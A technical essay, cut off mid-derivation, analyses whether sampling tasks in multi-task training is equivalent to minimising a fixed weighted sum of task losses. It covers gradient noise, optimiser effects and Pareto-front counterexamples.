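# Whether a task-sampling schedule amounts to a fixed weighted objective

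## The claim and what would count as proving it

Multi-task learning means training a single model on several tasks. A language model may learn from encyclopedias, mathematics and computer code, and a game-playing agent may learn from thousands of games. Training proceeds in small steps, and a schedule is the rule for choosing which tasks supply the data for each step.

Many researchers regard a task-sampling schedule as a weighted sum of the tasks' errors, so training on a task twice as often should amount to counting its errors double. Crawshaw (2020), in *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, described the weighting of errors as a continuous version of task scheduling. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, found other researchers using the two methods interchangeably without having established that they are the same. Whether they are depends largely on how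 "the same" is defined.

### Training one model on two tasks

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into both French and Romanian. They used 40,853,298 example sentence pairs for French and 610,320 for Romanian, a ratio of about 67 to 1.

The model's parameters, written together as θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The base model has 120 million of them. The task loss $L_i(\theta)$ measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on task i, averaged over that task's examples, so lower is better. The losses here are $L_{Fr}$ and $L_{Ro}$. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task and receives rewards instead of correct answers, minus the average reward can serve as the task loss.

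The gradient of a loss is the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise that loss fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step t and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. Computing the exact gradient would require a pass over all 41 million sentence pairs, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, called a batch. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every one has some random error.

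The program uses the schedule to fill the batch. In *PAC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, the program fills each place by picking task i with probability $p_i$ and then picking an example from that task. If the probabilities are proportional to dataset size, Romanian gets 1.5% of the places. Temperature sampling, described in the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), is a common way to give small datasets more places. It raises each dataset's share to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. With T = 5, Romanian's probability rises to about 30%.

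That 70/30 split will serve as the example from here on. With this split, the model goes through the Romanian data about 29 times for each pass through the French. This repetition makes overfitting more likely, where a model does well on the sentences it has trained on and worse on new ones, so developers also measure each task's loss on sentence pairs kept out of training.

A developer can favour Romanian without changing the sampling, by multiplying its loss by a loss weight $w_i$ before adding the losses up. Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, distinguish the roles of loss weights and sampling. Loss weights set how much a body of data should influence the objective, while sampling sets how often its examples appear, which affects how noisy the gradient estimates are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, make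 the related point that a larger sampling share increases both a task's exposure, meaning the total training it receives, and its influence on the parameters.

The tasks compete for the model's capacity, so usually no single setting of the parameters is best for both languages. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and strictly better on at least one. The losses of the models that no other model dominates make up the Pareto front. On a plot of French loss against Romanian loss, the front is a curve, and moving along it to lower the Romanian loss raises the French loss. Xin and colleagues say that a practitioner picks a point on the front using an "implicit or explicit" utility function, meaning some view of what each task is worth.

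### The claim in one line

Suppose the program draws task i with probability $p_i$ and then draws an example x from that task, on which the model has loss $\ell(x;\theta)$. The average loss over such draws is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x;\theta)] = \sum_i p_i\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(x;\theta) \mid \text{task } i] = \sum_i p_i L_i(\theta)$$

With the 70/30 split, this is $0.7L_{Fr} + 0.3L_{Ro}$. A weighted sum whose weights never change is called a fixed weighted sum, or a linear scalarization in the technical literature. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) give this equation in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* when they explain that they follow convention and implement scalarization by sampling.

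Crawshaw compares two developers. One minimises $L_1 + 2L_2$ with equal amounts of data from both tasks in every batch. The other fills each batch from a single task, choosing task 1 with probability 1/3 and task 2 with probability 2/3. Crawshaw expects similar results on average, though the two processes are not numerically equivalent. The first developer's average step is three times as long as the second's, but a change in learning rate would cancel this difference, because the relative priority of the tasks depends only on the ratio of the weights. *DataFlex* (2026) derives data mixtures as a special case of loss weighting but notes a practical difference. A loss weight takes effect only after the computer has processed the example, whereas a sampler can leave the example out and save that computation.

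A weighted sum also sets how much an improvement on one task counts relative to an improvement on another. With weights of 70% on French and 30% on Romanian, cutting the French loss by 0.03 lowers the sum exactly as much as cutting the Romanian loss by 0.07. A developer who picked 30% because it seemed to work has set that trade-off, perhaps without thinking about it.

This matters most to developers who train on many narrow tasks to avoid choosing one overall score. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents for XLand, a vast space of simulated games. The researchers wanted agents that fail completely on as few games as possible, are competent on as many as possible, and have broad rather than narrow ability. They wrote that these aims "cannot be encapsulated by a single number", so they compared agents by 51 numbers, the normalised scores at each percentile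 from the hardest game up to the median. But they trained each agent by updating its parameters to raise one number, its expected reward over the mix of games then in use. If the claim is right, that mix was a set of weights, and every training step used the kind of single overall score that the researchers had avoided in their evaluation.

Training of this kind is now common for language models. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model across 147 environments, which are simulated settings where the model does tasks and earns rewards. Probably nobody has a considered opinion on the relative worth of 147 environments. Sampling them all equally often would not avoid that judgment, because equal probabilities give equal priority only if the losses or rewards are on comparable scales. Crawshaw illustrates this with two classification tasks, where one task's loss has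 been multiplied by 1,000. The unweighted sum of the two losses then depends almost entirely on that task.

### Schedules that stay put, follow a plan or react

The one-line equation has no time variable, so it describes a fixed schedule, which keeps the same sampling probabilities or loss weights throughout training. Many schedules change during training. A pre-set schedule follows a plan that the developer writes before training starts. An adaptive schedule sets its next weights using measurements of the model made during training.

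One family of methods includes fixed, pre-set and adaptive schedules. RegMix trains many small models on different data mixtures, uses their final losses to predict the best mixture, and trains the large model on that mixture throughout, so its schedule is fixed. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extends this method by also recording the small models' losses during training. Its offline variant sets the full sequence of mixtures before the large model starts training, so the schedule is pre-set, even though it depends on measurements of other models. Its online variant stops at each switch point and measures the large model's own loss before choosing the next mixture, so the schedule is adaptive.

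At any single step, the equation still applies to all of these, with that step's probabilities in place of the $p_i$. It is unclear whether one set of weights can represent the whole run. Suppose a developer trains on French alone for the first half of the run and on 40% French and 60% Romanian for the second half. Total exposure is 70/30, as under the fixed schedule. For this run, the natural version of the claim is that only the totals matter, not the order. An adaptive schedule is more complicated because the weights depend on the model, which depends on the earlier weights. Two runs of the same program can end up with different totals.

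### Four readings

People who say that a schedule "is" a weighted sum may mean any of four things, listed here roughly from most to least demanding.

1. The same distribution of updates. At any given parameters, the random steps that the schedule produces have the same range of sizes and directions, with the same probabilities, as the steps from the weighted sum.
2. The same expected update at every step. The individual steps may differ, but their averages agree.
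3. The same final model. Whatever happens on the way, training ends with equivalent models.
4. The same set of reachable trade-offs. Whatever combination of task losses the schedule achieves, some choice of fixed weights achieves it too.

A toy case separates the first two. Suppose the model has a single parameter, and at its current value the French gradient is +1 and the Romanian gradient is −2. A developer who samples one task per step moves the parameter by −η with probability 0.7 and by +2η with probability 0.3, for an average of −0.1η. A developer who uses both tasks at every step, with loss weights 0.7 and 0.3, moves it by −0.1η every time. The two methods have the same average update, but no single sampled step matches the weighted one. Li and colleagues set out to analyse this gap between individual steps and their average in their 2024 paper. The averages agree for updates from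 the same parameters, but after one step the two developers have different models, so their gradients can differ as well.

For the third reading, literal equality would be too strict, since two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds will not normally produce the same 120 million parameter values. Researchers instead compare the task losses of the finished models. Two runs whose steps agree on average can still finish with different losses, because noise can lead them to different models and because training stops when the budget runs out, whether or not the loss has reached its minimum. Chen and colleagues define the trained model as the exact minimiser of its loss to keep the notation clear, but note that real pretraining only approximates it. Conversely, runs that differ at every step can produce equally good models.

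The fourth reading drops the requirement that the weights match the sampling probabilities. A schedule that averages 70/30 might end where fixed weights of 50/50 would have ended, and the claim would still be true. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) ask the corresponding question about the Pareto front, which is whether every point on it is the optimum of some weighted sum of the task losses. If so, no schedule can beat a well-chosen weighted sum trained to its optimum. If some points are not, it would still have to be shown that an actual schedule reaches them.

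Which reading matters depends on what the reader wants to know. An engineer deciding whether a complicated schedule is worth the trouble needs the fourth, that some fixed weights would have produced the same result. That reading is little help to someone who wants to know what the training was pushing the model towards, because you can know that such weights exist without knowing much about how the schedule led to the result. A later section compares several rival definitions of what a run has optimised.

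### A single objective need not be a weighted sum

Even if the claim clearly failed, a run could still have a single objective. For example, a developer may want to minimise the loss of whichever task is currently doing worst. Training can try to lower that one number, but no fixed weights reproduce it. Suppose three models have French and Romanian losses of (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 2). The third model is best by this measure, because its worse loss is 2 and the others' is 3. Under any fixed weights that sum to one, the third model scores 2 and the other two models' scores average 2, so at least one of them does at least as well as the third.

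*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) uses an objective of this type, $\min_\theta \max_q \sum_i q_i g_i(\theta)$. Here $g_i$ is the quantity to be reduced on task i, and the weights q shift towards the tasks where it is largest. The method can apply those weights by either resampling or reweighting the tasks. The geometric mean of the losses, which Crawshaw's survey also covers, is another single objective that is not a weighted sum. The XLand researchers considered the worst-case score but noted that if some games are impossible, the worst score never changes and the agent has nothing to learn from.

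The score a developer uses to choose a mixture is easy to confuse with the training objective. Chen and colleagues separate the inner problem, where training lowers the loss on a given mixture, from the outer problem, where the developer looks for the mixture that scores best on held-out data. A developer might choose 70% French and 30% Romanian because that mixture produced the best Romanian translations. The outer goal would then be Romanian alone, even though the training loss gave French more than twice the weight.

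### What each kind of evidence can settle

A proof can settle the claim exactly for models and training methods that meet its assumptions, and one counterexample can refute a general claim. Neither shows how often exceptions occur in large neural networks or whether they are large enough to matter.

Controlled experiments can test whether a schedule beats fixed weights. They usually train many models with different fixed weights, plot the front that these models trace, and check whether the schedule lands beyond it. But nobody can find the true front, because that would require testing every possible setting of the parameters. Choi and colleagues, following Xin and colleagues, therefore compare only the models that a fixed set of training settings can produce. A schedule that beats this observed front may beat fixed weights in general, or only the ones tested. Xin and colleagues warn that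 a poorly tuned fixed-weight baseline can create a false impression of improvement.

Published recipes are evidence of what developers do at full scale, where a matched comparison is often too expensive to run. They are weaker evidence of why it works, and even the proportions they state may not match those used in training. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a recipe for reinforcement learning across several domains, reports that attempts finish faster in some domains than in others, so the faster domains contribute more than their configured share in a given period. The developers added a sampler to correct for this, but it acts on completed attempts, and a later filter discards some of those before they reach the model. The configured ratio can therefore differ from the ratio in the gradient, which is the one the weights in the equation represent.

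## Proof of the equivalence for fixed sampling, and its limits

A developer can get the 70/30 split between French and Romanian by sampling at those rates, or by drawing pairs at random from the pooled data, which is 98.5% French, and using loss weights to make up for the shortage of Romanian. A short proof shows that the two methods have exactly the same average gradient. But the proof doesn't cover noise, and most training programs also process gradients in ways other than averaging.

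### The proof

Let $p_i$ be the share the developer wants for task $i$, $q_i$ the task's natural share (its fraction of the pooled examples), and $G_i(\theta)$ the average gradient over the task's examples.

Under sampling, the program picks task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and an example from that task has average gradient $G_i(\theta)$. The average gradient over all draws is therefore $\sum_i p_i G_i(\theta)$.

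Under weighting, the program draws an example of task i with probability $q_i$ and multiplies its loss, and hence its gradient, by $w_i = p_i/q_i$. The average over all draws is

$$\sum_i q_i \cdot \frac{p_i}{q_i}\, G_i(\theta) = \sum_i p_i\, G_i(\theta)$$

The natural shares cancel, so both averages equal the gradient of the fixed weighted sum $\sum_i p_i L_i(\theta)$. Averaging several draws into a batch does not change this. For the 70/30 split, the loss weights under natural sampling are about 0.71 for French and 20 for Romanian.

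The argument requires that both methods start from the same parameters and that every task with a target share has some data in the pool. It assumes nothing about the shape of the losses, so it covers neural networks as well as simple regressions. Statisticians call this technique importance sampling. *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling* (2015) states the general form, in which samples are drawn from a convenient distribution and each is weighted by the ratio of its target probability to its sampling probability.

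Li and colleagues prove the result in *Upsample or Upweight?* for temperature sampling, where the target shares come from the dataset sizes $n_i$:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{n_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1, each task's share is proportional to the size of its dataset, and as T grows the shares approach equality. Romanian's share is 11% at T = 2 and 49% at T = 100. The matching loss weight for task i is $p_i(T)/p_i(1)$. The formula uses only dataset sizes, so it doesn't depend on a task's difficulty or importance.

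### What the stated probabilities leave out

As with the configured ratios in *Apriel-Reasoner*, the probabilities in the sampler's settings can differ from the $p_i$ in the average loss.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a program often averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch. Suppose the sampler picks tasks A and B equally often, but A's examples are 100 tokens long and B's are 900. A batch with n examples of each has 100n tokens from A and 900n from B, so its loss is

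$$\frac{100n\,L_A + 900n\,L_B}{1000n} = 0.1\,L_A + 0.9\,L_B$$

The developer has set a 50/50 sampling split between A and B, but is training with weights of 10/90. To get equal weights, the program can average the loss over each example's tokens and then over examples, or sample A nine times as often as B.

The weights also depend on the batch size. If every batch holds a single example, dividing by that example's token count removes the effect of length, and the weights are 50/50. With two randomly drawn examples per batch, a quarter of the batches contain only A, a quarter only B and half both, so A's average weight is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. The weights approach 10/90 as the batches grow.

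Masking causes a similar discrepancy. Developers often exclude some tokens from the loss, such as the text of a question when they want the model to learn only the answer. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li and colleagues state their mixtures of general knowledge and mathematics, such as 7:1, in tokens counted before masking. If masking removed half the mathematics tokens and no others, a 7:1 mixture would be 14:1 in the loss. Their weighting method keeps a separate running count of the tokens that enter the loss.

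A task's weight also depends on the scale of its loss. For example, measuring one task's loss in bits instead of natural-log units raises its weight by 44% relative to the others.

Even when tasks have their intended weights, a task with larger gradients has more effect on each step. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, found in computer vision that gradient sizes differ more between tasks than between examples of the same task. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) reports that in reinforcement learning of language models, tasks with large gradients dominate the updates as if they had higher learning rates, but do not improve correspondingly faster. The proof still holds, because it concerns the weights in the sum and does not imply that equal weights give equal progress.

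### Equal averages, unequal noise

To compare the noise, let $s_i$ be the average squared length of the gradient on a single example of task i. Under sampling, the mean squared gradient over all draws is

$$\sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

Under weighting, the factor $p_i/q_i$ enters squared, and only one of the two copies of $q_i$ in the denominator cancels:

$$\sum_i q_i \left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)^2 s_i = \sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{q_i}\, s_i$$

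The variance is the mean square minus the squared length of the average gradient. Since the methods have the same average gradient, the one with the larger mean square has the larger variance.

If the natural shares are 90% and 10%, the target shares are 50% and 50%, and the gradients on both tasks have length 1, the mean squared gradient is 1 under sampling and 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 = 2.78 under weighting. Nearly all of the 2.78 comes from the second task, which appears in one draw out of ten with a weight of 5. For the French and Romanian data with a 70/30 target, the mean squared gradient under weighting is about 6.6. The weighted run mostly takes small steps on French and occasionally takes a very large one on Romanian.

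In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li and colleagues state as a theorem that weighting always has at least as much variance as temperature sampling. Their proof uses the inequality $\sum_i p_i^2/q_i \ge 1$, which is correct, but applies it by taking a single squared gradient outside the sum over tasks. That step is valid only if all tasks have the same mean squared gradient, and without that assumption the theorem is false. For example, with the same shares and mean squared gradients of 10 on the large dataset and 0.1 on the small one, weighting gives 0.278 × 10 + 2.5 × 0.1 = 3.03, while sampling gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05.

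With two tasks, the order reverses when the ratio of their mean squared gradients exceeds the inverse ratio of their loss weights. In the 90/10 example the weights are 0.56 and 5, so the large dataset's mean squared gradient must be more than nine times the small one's. For French and Romanian the threshold is about 29, so typical French gradients would have to be more than five times as long as Romanian ones. That difference seems large for two translation tasks, and the theorem's conclusion held when Li and colleagues measured gradient noise in their translation runs. The conclusion is less reliable for tasks as different as chess and essay writing.

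The theory of importance sampling explains the reversal. *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling* gives the least noisy rule, which is to draw in proportion to the target probability times the size of the quantity being averaged. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) restates the rule for single training examples, where the size is the length of the example's gradient. When all gradients are equally long, the rule is to draw at the target shares, as sampling does. With mean squared gradients of 10 and 0.1, it is to draw 91% from the large dataset and 9% from the small one. The natural shares of 90/10 happen to be close to this, so weighting is less noisy than sampling.

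Many programs fix the number of examples each task gets in a batch instead of drawing it at random, so only the spread of gradients within each task adds noise. Salmani and colleagues show that the best number of examples is proportional to the task's weight in the objective times that spread. In one of their regression experiments, the loss weights and the sampling should move in opposite directions. One domain had noisier labels (a variance of 20 against 1) but also far larger inputs. Their method for loss weights gave more weight to the cleaner domain, while their sampling method took more examples from the noisy one, where the gradients varied most.

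Noise can affect the result even when the tasks do not compete. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li and colleagues analyse a regression in which two domains use separate parts of the model, so one setting of the parameters is perfect for both. They compare two methods. The first keeps the mixture fixed and tunes each domain's loss weight, which in plain SGD acts as a separate learning rate. The second changes the mixture and tunes one shared learning rate. Li and colleagues prove that after any finite number of steps, the second method cannot match the first on both domains. Changing the mixture gives one domain fewer examples per batch and so noisier gradients, which no learning rate can fully offset.

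### Why noise can decide where training ends

*Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) gives an example in which the extra noise of weighting drives training away from the best solution. The model has one parameter, θ, and the data come from two groups. Group one's loss has its minimum at θ = −1 and is flat for positive θ. Group two's loss is the mirror image, with its minimum at θ = +1. The target shares are 0.4 for group one and 0.6 for group two, so θ = +1 is the better minimum, but the data are 90% group one and 10% group two. The learning rate is 0.5.

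Near θ = +1, only group two's examples move the parameter. Sampling draws such an example with probability 0.6, and each one halves the parameter's distance to the minimum. On average, each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55, so the parameter settles at the minimum.

Under weighting, group two's examples arrive with probability 0.1 and a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. Each step on one of these examples now overshoots the minimum and leaves the parameter twice as far away on the other side. The squared distance is multiplied on average by 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.30 per step, so it grows. A run that starts at 1.1 moves to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2 and 2.6 on its first four examples from group two, and the fifth takes it to −2.2. From there, group one's examples, with a weight of only 0.44, move it to the worse minimum, where it settles.

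Under both methods, the average signed distance from θ = +1 shrinks by 30% per step as long as the parameter stays on that side. The averages are exactly equal, but this doesn't help, because overshoots in opposite directions cancel in the average.

A smaller learning rate removes this instability. Weighting is stable at θ = +1 for learning rates up to 1/3, whereas sampling is stable up to 2. An and colleagues then use a second example, with V-shaped losses, to argue that a small learning rate is not always enough. Sampling has about equal noise at the two minima, but weighting with the same shares has about 180 times as much variance at the better one. The parameter therefore escapes from the better minimum more easily, and in the long run it is more likely to be at the worse one. With a very small learning rate, however, an escape could take longer than any real training run.

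The paper's title is also more general than its argument. If group one's loss in the first example were ten times as large, θ = −1 would be the better minimum. At a learning rate of 0.3, sampling would be unstable there and weighting would be stable, because weighting shrinks the steps of the group that now has the steep loss. The variance calculation shows the same reversal. Sampling is the safer choice when the rare group needs a large weight and the groups' gradients are of similar size.

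An and colleagues also trained small neural networks on real data. In one experiment, the networks ranked a bank's clients by how likely they were to accept a marketing offer, which about one in nine had accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, sampling averaged 0.952 over ten runs, weighting 0.931 and training without correction 0.928. In predicting house prices, sampling had 12 to 15% less squared error than weighting. The bank experiment used the optimiser's default settings for every method. According to the theory, weighting needs a smaller learning rate, so tuning each method separately might have closed some of the gap.

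### Adam and gradient clipping

The optimiser in those two experiments was Adam, which does not take plain gradient steps. For each parameter, it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and then updates

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

Here α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, rewrite the fraction, ignoring ε, as

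$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} = \frac{\text{sign}(m)}{\sqrt{1 + (v - m^2)/m^2}}$$

The sign of the average gradient sets the direction of the step for each parameter, and the noise relative to that average sets its length. Two methods with equal average gradients but different noise therefore take different steps, even on average.

If a parameter has a gradient of +1 on task A and −1 on task B, with natural shares of 50/50 and target shares of 10/90, its average gradient is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 under both methods. Under sampling, every squared gradient is 1, so $m/\sqrt{v}$ is −0.80 once the running averages have settled. Under weighting, the two tasks are drawn equally often with weights of 0.2 and 1.8, so the gradients are +0.2 and −1.8. Their mean square is (0.04 + 3.24)/2 = 1.64, and $m/\sqrt{v}$ is −0.8/1.28, or about −0.62.

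With one parameter, a higher learning rate would make up the difference. That no longer works when there are several parameters, because Adam rescales each one separately. Add a second parameter that only task A uses, with a gradient of −1 on A and 0 on B:

| | Average gradient, both methods | Adam step, sampling | Adam step, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter used by both tasks | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.62 |
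| Parameter used only by task A | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.71 |

Weighting shortens the step for the first parameter and more than doubles it for the second, so the model moves in a different direction. For a parameter that only one task uses, with a constant gradient on that task, the normalised step has length $\sqrt{p_i}$ under sampling and $\sqrt{q_i}$ under weighting. The loss weight cancels because Adam divides by the scale of the gradients it receives, so multiplying task A's loss by 100 would not change the steps for a parameter that only task A uses.

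Elich and colleagues call this partial invariance to loss scale and suggest treating Adam itself as a loss-weighting method. The invariance is only partial because a larger weight can still make one task's gradient outweigh the others in parameters that several tasks share. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li and colleagues likewise caution that interpreting loss weights as separate learning rates is exact for SGD but only an abstraction for optimisers that transform gradients nonlinearly.

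Larger batches reduce the discrepancy. With 100 examples per batch, the first parameter's normalised step has a magnitude above 0.99 under both methods, because averaging removes most of the noise that Adam responds to. In a real network, gradients also vary widely within each task, so a much larger batch may be needed.

Gradient clipping is another nonlinear step. If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a limit, the program shrinks the gradient to that limit. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), for example, combines a limit of 1.0 with AdamW, a variant of Adam. With the earlier 90/10 data, a 50/50 target, gradients of length 1 and one example per step, sampling never exceeds this limit. Under weighting, the rare task's gradients have length 5 and clipping cuts them to 1, while the common task's gradients of length 0.56 pass unchanged. The rare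 task then contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 on average and the common task 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.5, so the rare task's share is about 17% instead of 50%. Mixing many examples into each batch reduces this effect too.

### Repeated passes over a small dataset

In the proof, $L_i$ is the average loss over the examples in the dataset, so the proof does not cover overfitting. Suppose training makes about 41 million draws, one for each sentence pair in the French and Romanian data. Weighting goes through each dataset about once, with a weight of 20 on every Romanian pair, while sampling at 70/30 goes through the Romanian data about 20 times and covers 71% of the French.

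Each Romanian pair gets the same total weight either way, but sampling spreads that weight over repeated visits. On the first visit the pair is new to the model, so its gradient is a fair estimate of the gradient on unseen Romanian text. On later visits the model has already adjusted to that pair, and each visit can reduce the remaining error, including error that comes from quirks of the sentence. Sampling is therefore less noisy here but more prone to overfitting, and Li and colleagues saw both effects in their translation runs.

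If the run is long enough, weighting a rare class has the same limits as repeating its examples. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) show in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* that copying every example of a rare class a fixed number of times gives exactly the training loss with that number as the weight. They tested copying on clothing images, with 6,000 examples in each common class and six in each rare one, at rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Copying helped. In one network, accuracy on the rare classes rose from 15% to 41% at the best rate. The best rate was never 1,000, although that rate makes the classes equal in the loss. A loss weight of 1,000 defines the same objective on the same six images, so it adds no information about what other images of that class look like.

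## Which trade-offs a fixed weighted sum can reach

In its weakest form, the claim is that training with some fixed set of weights would have done at least as well on every task as training with the schedule. This is true if the task losses are convex and training converges. Without convexity, it can be false even with two tasks and one parameter.

### Convex losses

A loss is convex if its value at a weighted average of two parameter settings is never above the same weighted average of their losses. For example, the loss at the setting halfway between θ and θ′ is at most the average of the losses at θ and θ′. The squared-error loss of linear regression is convex, but the losses of neural networks generally are not.

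Xin and colleagues state the theorem for this case, which is that every point on the Pareto front minimises some fixed weighted sum. To see why, take a model θ* on the front, and let A be the set of all loss combinations that some model matches or improves on:

$$A = \{v : \text{some } \theta \text{ has } L_i(\theta) \le v_i \text{ for every task } i\}$$

Because the losses are convex, A has no dents, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The losses of θ* lie on the edge of A, since otherwise some model would beat θ* on every task. The supporting-hyperplane theorem guarantees that through any edge point of a convex set there is a flat boundary (a line for two tasks, a plane for three) with the whole set on one side. In symbols, there are numbers $w_i$, not all zero, such that

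$$\sum_i w_i v_i \ge \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta^*) \quad \text{for every } v \text{ in } A$$

No $w_i$ can be negative, because A contains points with arbitrarily large $v_i$, and a negative $w_i$ would make the left side smaller than the right at some of them. Rescaling the $w_i$ to sum to one gives loss weights for which no model has a lower weighted sum than θ*.

For example, let $L_1 = (x-1)^2$ and $L_2 = (x+1)^2$, where $x$ is the model's only parameter. The front consists of every $x$ from −1 to 1, and the weighted sum has its minimum at $x = w_1 - w_2$. Weights of 70/30 give $x = 0.4$, and varying the weights from 0/100 to 100/0 gives every point on the front.

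So in the convex case, no schedule can beat well-chosen fixed weights trained to convergence. The theorem doesn't show how to find those weights, and it doesn't apply to a run that stops early. If part of the front is straight, all the points on that part minimise the same weighted sum, so the weights alone don't determine which of them training will reach.

### Two dips

Now replace the two parabolas with losses that are close to 1 almost everywhere and dip to 0 at one point:

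$$L_1 = 1 - e^{-(x-1)^2}, \qquad L_2 = 1 - e^{-(x+1)^2}$$

The front is again every x from −1 to 1, since moving right lowers the first loss and raises the second.

| x | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Equally weighted average | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

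At x = 0 the slopes of the two losses cancel under equal weights, so an exact gradient step would leave the model there. But x = 0 is a local maximum of the average loss, where the second derivative is −2/e, or about −0.74. After any small disturbance, gradient descent moves x away from 0 to a solution of x = tanh(2x), near 0.96 or −0.96, where the model has almost mastered one task and almost completely failed the other.

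Unequal weights don't help. At each x between −1 and 1, exactly one pair of weights makes the slopes cancel (equal weights at x = 0), and the second derivative of that weighted sum has the same sign as $1/(1-x^2) - 2$. This is negative whenever x is between −0.71 and 0.71, so training with fixed weights cannot settle anywhere on the front between losses of (0.08, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.08). *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) used a version of this pair of losses with any number of parameters as a test problem. In that paper, 100 runs with randomly chosen fixed weights reached only the extremes of the front.

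A simple adaptive schedule that always trains on the task with the larger loss reaches the middle. When x is to the right of 0, that is task 2, whose gradient step moves x left. When x is to the left of 0, it is task 1, whose step moves x right. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step near the middle is about 0.07 long, so x moves back and forth across 0 and the losses stay near (0.63, 0.63).

This schedule uses each task half the time, so its average weights are 50/50, the same as those of the fixed schedule that ends at (0.00, 0.98). A pre-set schedule that alternated the two tasks would have the same average, and the model would also drift away from the middle. This schedule keeps the model in the middle because its choice of task depends on x.

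The adaptive schedule still has a single objective, the larger of the two losses, which is not a weighted sum. Each of its steps is a gradient step on that objective. The schedule settles at x = 0, which minimizes the objective but is the worst point between the two dips of the equally weighted sum. A later section gives a general test for whether an adaptive rule has such an objective.

Minimising the maximum with unequal weights reaches the rest of the front. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the classical method. It subtracts from each loss a reference value just below the lowest loss attainable on that task, which here is practically zero, then multiplies each difference by a fixed factor and minimises the largest result. For instance, factors of 0.74 and 0.26 put the minimum at x = 0.4. Every Pareto-optimal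 model minimises such a maximum for some choice of factors, whether or not the losses are convex. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) draws the same contrast with weighted sums. A list of fixed numbers can therefore specify any trade-off on the front if the program minimises the largest weighted loss instead of the sum.

The maximum has a kink where the largest loss changes from one task to another, which slows gradient descent. The 2024 paper replaces it with a smooth approximation,

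$$\mu \log \sum_i e^{\lambda_i (L_i - z_i)/\mu}$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the fixed factors, $z_i$ the reference values and μ sets the amount of smoothing. Too much smoothing brings the old problem back. In the two-dip example with equal factors of 0.5, x = 0 is a minimum only if μ is below about 0.37.

A developer who cares about average loss over many requests can do better than the balanced model by keeping both lopsided models and tossing a coin to decide which one handles each request. The expected losses are (0.49, 0.49), lower on both tasks than the balanced model's 0.63. Hu and colleagues propose this kind of randomised network as a remedy for the limits of weighted sums. Randomising makes the set of achievable expected losses convex, so the supporting-hyperplane argument applies again. The coin toss doesn't help if each user needs a model that is tolerable at both tasks, because half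 the time it selects a model that is nearly useless for the task at hand.

### Linear networks with too few shared features

Hu and colleagues found this failure in linear networks trained on ordinary regression tasks, so it is not limited to artificial pairs of losses. Their model has k tasks with the same inputs. A shared layer turns each input into q numbers, called features, and each task predicts its target from a weighted combination of those features.

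In this analysis, a model is under-parametrised when q is less than k, so that the tasks have to compete for the shared features. If q is at least k, every task can reach the lowest loss that any linear predictor allows. An under-parametrised model can still have thousands of parameters in its shared layer. The analysis assumes that no task's best predictions are a combination of the other tasks' best predictions.

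With q = 1 there is a single shared feature. Write $\hat y_i$ for task i's best linear predictions over the training examples and s for the feature's values, scaled to length one. The feature then lowers task i's loss by

$$\langle \hat y_i, s\rangle^2$$

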